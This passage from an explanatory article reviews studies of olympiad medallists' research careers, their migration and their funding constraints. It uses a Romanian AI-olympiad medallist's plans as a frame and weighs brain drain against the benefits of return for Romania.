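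Agarwal and Gaule give larger gaps for the poorest group than the table does, 34% for publications and 56% for citations. They treat differences in logarithms as percentages, which is accurate only when the differences are small. The table converts the differences to percentages properly, but its figures are still approximate because Agarwal and Gaule added one to everyone's count to include people who had published nothing.

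Romania was a lower-middle-income country in 2000, so its contestants belong in the third row. The World Bank now classifies it as high-income, so Burileanu's generation may have better chances than those in the table.

The study cannot establish why the gap exists. Universities in poorer countries may be worse, or graduates there may need to earn money sooner. Some students may also enter the contest mainly to get into a good university and have little interest in mathematical research.

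Yuret (2024), in *Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists*, searched the internet for 2,785 medallists from 1986 to 2005. He found that those from poorer countries were just as likely as those from richer countries to become academic mathematicians, whereas Agarwal and Gaule had found them less likely to. In both studies, medallists from richer countries did better in research. The findings on who enters the profession may differ because the studies covered different years, or because one search was more thorough, since people from poorer countries may be harder to find online.

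Many medallists leave research. More than three quarters of the non-academic jobs that Yuret found were in software or in economics and finance. By the blogger xquant's count in *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up?*, the proportion of gold medallists taking doctorates fell by about 1% a year over 15 years. xquant guesses that technology and finance have become more attractive. This is plausible, and it probably applies even more to a student who can already train neural networks.

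### The medallists who moved abroad

The three countries on Burileanu's list correspond to the three destination categories in a migration study, with the Netherlands falling under "other countries". *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) recorded where about 2,200 IMO medallists from 1981 to 2000 were working in 2016. It compared medallists from the same country who had the same score in the same contest year.

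| Where the medallist worked | Publications weighted by citations (stayers = 1) | Spoke at the International Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Home country | 1 | 0.8% |
| United States | 5.2 | 6.0% |
| Britain | 2.8 | 1.5% |
| Other countries | 3.2 | 1.8% |

The American advantage is large. The figures for Britain and for the other countries are too imprecise to rank against each other. For congress speakers, neither figure differs reliably from the one for people who stayed in their own country.

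The study does not show that moving to America makes a mathematician five times as productive. The researchers found only 55% of the medallists online and assumed that the rest still lived in their home countries. Active mathematicians are easy to find, so most of the missing medallists have probably published little, and counting them all as stayers lowers the stayers' average output.

The way researchers count medallists they can't find can change the result a lot. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country has 100 medallists. Researchers find 30 abroad, who average 100 citations, and 30 at home, who average 60. They can't find the other 40, who have no citations. Among the medallists they found, those abroad average 1.7 times as many citations as those at home. But if the researchers count the missing 40 as living at home, the home average falls to about 26 and the ratio rises to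 3.9.

People who move also differ from people who stay in ways that an olympiad score at 17 doesn't measure. A medallist who badly wants to do research has more reason to go to a leading American department, and might have published more than the others even without moving.

For Burileanu's plan, the biggest gap is that the study can't distinguish people who returned from people who never left. If he studied in Britain for three years and then took a job in Constanța, the study would count him as a stayer. The table therefore shows how people who were abroad in 2016 had done, but not the value of going abroad and coming back.

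### Money decides where many of them study

Far more olympiad contestants want to study in the United States than manage to. In 2019 Agarwal and colleagues surveyed 610 IMO contestants, most of them recent, from 76 countries. Among those from developing countries, 66% would have chosen an American university if they could have studied anywhere, but only 25% went to one. Only 11% wanted to study in their own country, but 51% ended up doing so.

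The main obstacle was money. Of the contestants from developing countries who hadn't applied to American universities, 57% called tuition or living costs a very important reason. Only 11 to 15% of non-applicants, whether from rich or developing countries, called the immigration climate a very important reason. When asked to choose between a higher-ranked university without funding and a lower-ranked one with funding, contestants from developing countries chose the funded place 27 percentage points more often than the others.

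A gold medal can help here, since some universities recruit and fund medallists. MIT attracted 25% of the foreign IMO contestants in the sample. Yuret found that MIT had educated more foreign medallists than any country other than the United States.

Costs differ a lot among the three countries on Burileanu's list. As an EU citizen, he would pay the same fees as Dutch students in the Netherlands, but British universities have charged most new EU students the much higher international rate since 2021. Semafor's *Chinese whizzes win global math prize* (2026) reports that admissions to doctoral programmes at top American institutions fell 15% this year, which doesn't directly affect a first degree but matters to a student who hopes to stay on for research.

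### Does the contest cause the success?

Olympiad medals are a good predictor of scientific success. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025) report that medallists from the international science olympiads win 10% of the world's most prestigious science prizes, although only about 1,000 students win medals each year. Even so, only three in 100 gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad go on to win such a prize.

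But contest results can predict success in science even if the contest doesn't cause it. The contest may simply identify teenagers who would have become good scientists anyway.

Comparing contestants who only just won a better medal with those who only just missed it can separate a medal's effect from that of ability. A point more or less at the cut-off is largely luck, so the two groups should be about equally able, and any later difference between them should come from the medal. Agarwal and Gaule made this comparison for the IMO and found no sign that a better medal made people more likely to take a doctorate.

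By that measure, getting gold rather than silver probably matters little to the research career of a student at the cut-off. The comparison doesn't test the effect of taking part, the years of training beforehand, or any effect on other people. *Finding Young Einsteins* cites a Brazilian study by Diana Moreira in which an honourable mention in the national mathematics olympiad raised the confidence of both the winners and their schoolmates.

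Training does at least raise scores. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) ran a randomised trial with 620 gifted students nominated by national olympiad organisations in 44 countries. One group got a free 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, and the other got an equivalent textbook and a study plan.

Students with a place on the course scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on the final exam on average, enough to move a median student to about the 56th percentile. Only 15% kept up with the course to the end, and about half hardly took part. For those who stayed fully engaged, the estimated gain was 0.66 standard deviations, enough to reach about the 75th percentile.

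An olympiad score is therefore partly a result of teaching and persistence, and two students with equal scores may have had very different help. But the trial measured exam results a few months later, and it is still unknown whether the training also makes people better scientists at 35.

All these studies begin with students whose talent someone had already noticed. *The Economics of Talent* (2025), in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *F&D*, counts 86 IMO gold medals for Romania and three for all of Africa. Talent can't be distributed that unevenly. A Romanian teenager with a gift for mathematics has a good chance of meeting a teacher who knows about olympiads, and much of the contest system's benefit may come then, years before anyone wins a medal.

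### Will AI medallists follow the same path?

The informatics olympiad is a closer guide to Burileanu's career than the mathematics olympiad, and its best contestants are less likely to earn a doctorate. An earlier draft, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), traced the top 100 contestants in each of five science olympiads in 2000. Of the mathematics contestants, 65% had a doctorate, compared with 46% of the informatics contestants and about 1% of the general American population.

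The lower figure doesn't mean that informatics contestants achieved less, because programmers and people who train models can get interesting, well-paid work without a doctorate. Much of the leading AI research also happens in companies, which publish only some of it. If Burileanu built an important AI system at a company, a study that counted mathematics papers wouldn't include it.

The IOAI may predict careers better than the IMO does, because its tasks resemble the daily work of an AI researcher, who also has an idea, trains a model and tries to find out why it failed. IMO problems are less like mathematical research, because each is known to have a solution that fits on a few pages. But the IOAI may also predict careers worse, because AI agents can already do much of what it tests. Research mathematics changes slowly, so the students who competed at the IMO in 1990 entered a profession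 much like the one their teachers knew, which Burileanu probably won't do.

The older samples also contain few girls, who historically made up less than a tenth of IMO contestants. *Career Paths of European Girls’ Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) Medalists* (2026) matches medallists from the girls' contest with boys from the IMO and finds no significant difference in how often they moved abroad. The girls were less likely to study mathematics or complete a doctorate, but those differences were not statistically significant among girls who had also competed at the IMO.

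### How many Romanians leave, and how many return?

A very large number of people emigrate from Romania, but good recent figures on its computing graduates are hard to find. The Next Web cites a European Commission assessment that Romania trains many IT graduates and has persistent trouble keeping them, but the article gives no counts. Recent official figures on skilled emigrants and on students who return have not turned up either.

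The older figures cover the whole population. ANSA's *Romania* (2018) reported that over 3.6 million people had left in 20 years, and that 47% of young Romanians had concrete plans to go. The second figure surely overstates the share who left, since some people don't carry out their plans.

In a newer survey by the market research company MKOR (2026), 70% of Romanians living abroad ruled out moving back in the short term. MKOR concludes that emigrants are unlikely to return after about five years away. A first degree takes three or four years, so Burileanu could finish one abroad within that time, but staying for a doctorate would take him well past five years.

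Surveys like this exaggerate how permanent emigration is, because they exclude everyone who has already gone home. For example, if 100 students leave and 40 return after their degrees, a survey of those abroad covers only the remaining 60. If 42 of those 60 rule out returning, the survey result is 70%, although only 42 of the original 100 have ruled it out. MKOR's respondents also include many people who left for work rather than study, whose reasons for staying may be different.

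### What earlier Romanian medallists did

Since 1990, most Romanian IMO medallists have gone to Western universities, mainly American ones, according to *Is there an impact of mathematical competitions on the development of mathematical research?* (Berinde and Gologan, 2014). Before that, the communist regime made studying abroad almost impossible. The share of contestants who stayed in mathematics also fell, from 80% to 50%.

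Berinde and Gologan list successful mathematicians who had won IMO medals. For the period from 1970 to the early 1990s, they make clear where 20 of them worked, 13 of them abroad. They chose people with impressive careers, so this isn't a fair sample, but it shows that some medallists stayed or came back and did well.

Ciprian Manolescu is the best-known example of a medallist who left. He had perfect scores at the 1995, 1996 and 1997 IMOs and became a professor in California. Nicușor Dan won gold in 1987, with a perfect score, and again in 1988. He took his doctorate in Paris, returned to work at the Institute of Mathematics in Bucharest, and became president of Romania in 2025. His path up to his work at the institute is close to the one Burileanu describes.

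Younger medallists have been divided about whether to stay in Romania. One says in an undated Revista Cariere feature, *Medaliile rămân, olimpicii pleacă* ("The medals stay, the olympiad winners leave"), that he needs to live near good universities and that only an irrational attachment to the land and its people could bring him back. Andrei Popa, a silver medallist in informatics, planned to study in Bucharest but was also considering going abroad.

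### Does Romania lose when they go?

When medallists leave, teaching in Romania may suffer. Berinde and Gologan write that Romanian mathematics faculties no longer have a significant number of excellent students. The students who remain have fewer strong classmates to learn from, and future olympiad teams may also be weaker. Two of the three people who trained the 2025 AI team were students at Romanian universities. If every medallist left at 19, the country would have to find its young coaches elsewhere. The public also pays for the schools and contests that produce medallists, while other countries collect most of the taxes on their later salaries.

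Emigration may help Romania through money, contacts and incentives. ANSA reported that emigrants sent home €55 billion between 2007 and 2018, or about €5 billion a year, though most of that must have come from ordinary workers. In MKOR's survey, 61% of respondents had invested in Romania, mostly to secure family assets rather than to prepare for a return. The benefit from contacts applies more specifically to researchers. Berinde and Gologan credit Romanian mathematicians at foreign universities with strengthening the work of mathematicians at home through joint research.

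According to the incentives argument, more students work hard at mathematics because it can get them into a famous university. Berinde and Gologan also describe this effect. It can leave a country with more skilled people than if nobody could leave, but only if it greatly increases the number of students who become skilled. Suppose 100 students would reach a high level if they all had to stay. If half of those who reach that level leave for good, the prospect of leaving has to double the number to 200 just to keep 100 in Romania. If a fifth of the leavers return, 60% end up in Romania, and about 167 are enough.

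Romania already had a strong olympiad tradition under communism, so the prospect of studying abroad probably hasn't doubled its number of excellent young mathematicians. Romania's overall gain or loss therefore depends heavily on whether medallists return. Those who come back after a few years bring foreign training and contacts, and can also teach. When medallists never return, Romania probably loses more than it gains, even if science as a whole benefits from their leaving.

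### What could bring them back

Prize money is unlikely to keep many medallists in Romania, because the best laboratories would still be abroad after a single payment. No figures were found for what the Romanian state pays its 2026 medallists. A funded university place might persuade more of them to stay, since contestants in the survey by Agarwal and colleagues often preferred funding to a higher ranking. But most of their choices were between two well-known universities in the same foreign country, and a Romanian university would have to overcome a bigger difference in reputation.

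Among those already abroad, MKOR found that 44% named better healthcare as a condition for returning, and the same share named a competitive salary. A researcher in his twenties may care more about good colleagues than about hospitals. Agarwal and colleagues point to Brazil's Institute of Pure and Applied Mathematics, a public institute that attracts talent from all over South America. Romania's own Institute of Mathematics is similar but smaller, and 80% of its members in 2014 were former IMO students, according to Berinde and Gologan. An AI institute of that kind would also need expensive computers and salaries competitive with those at technology companies.
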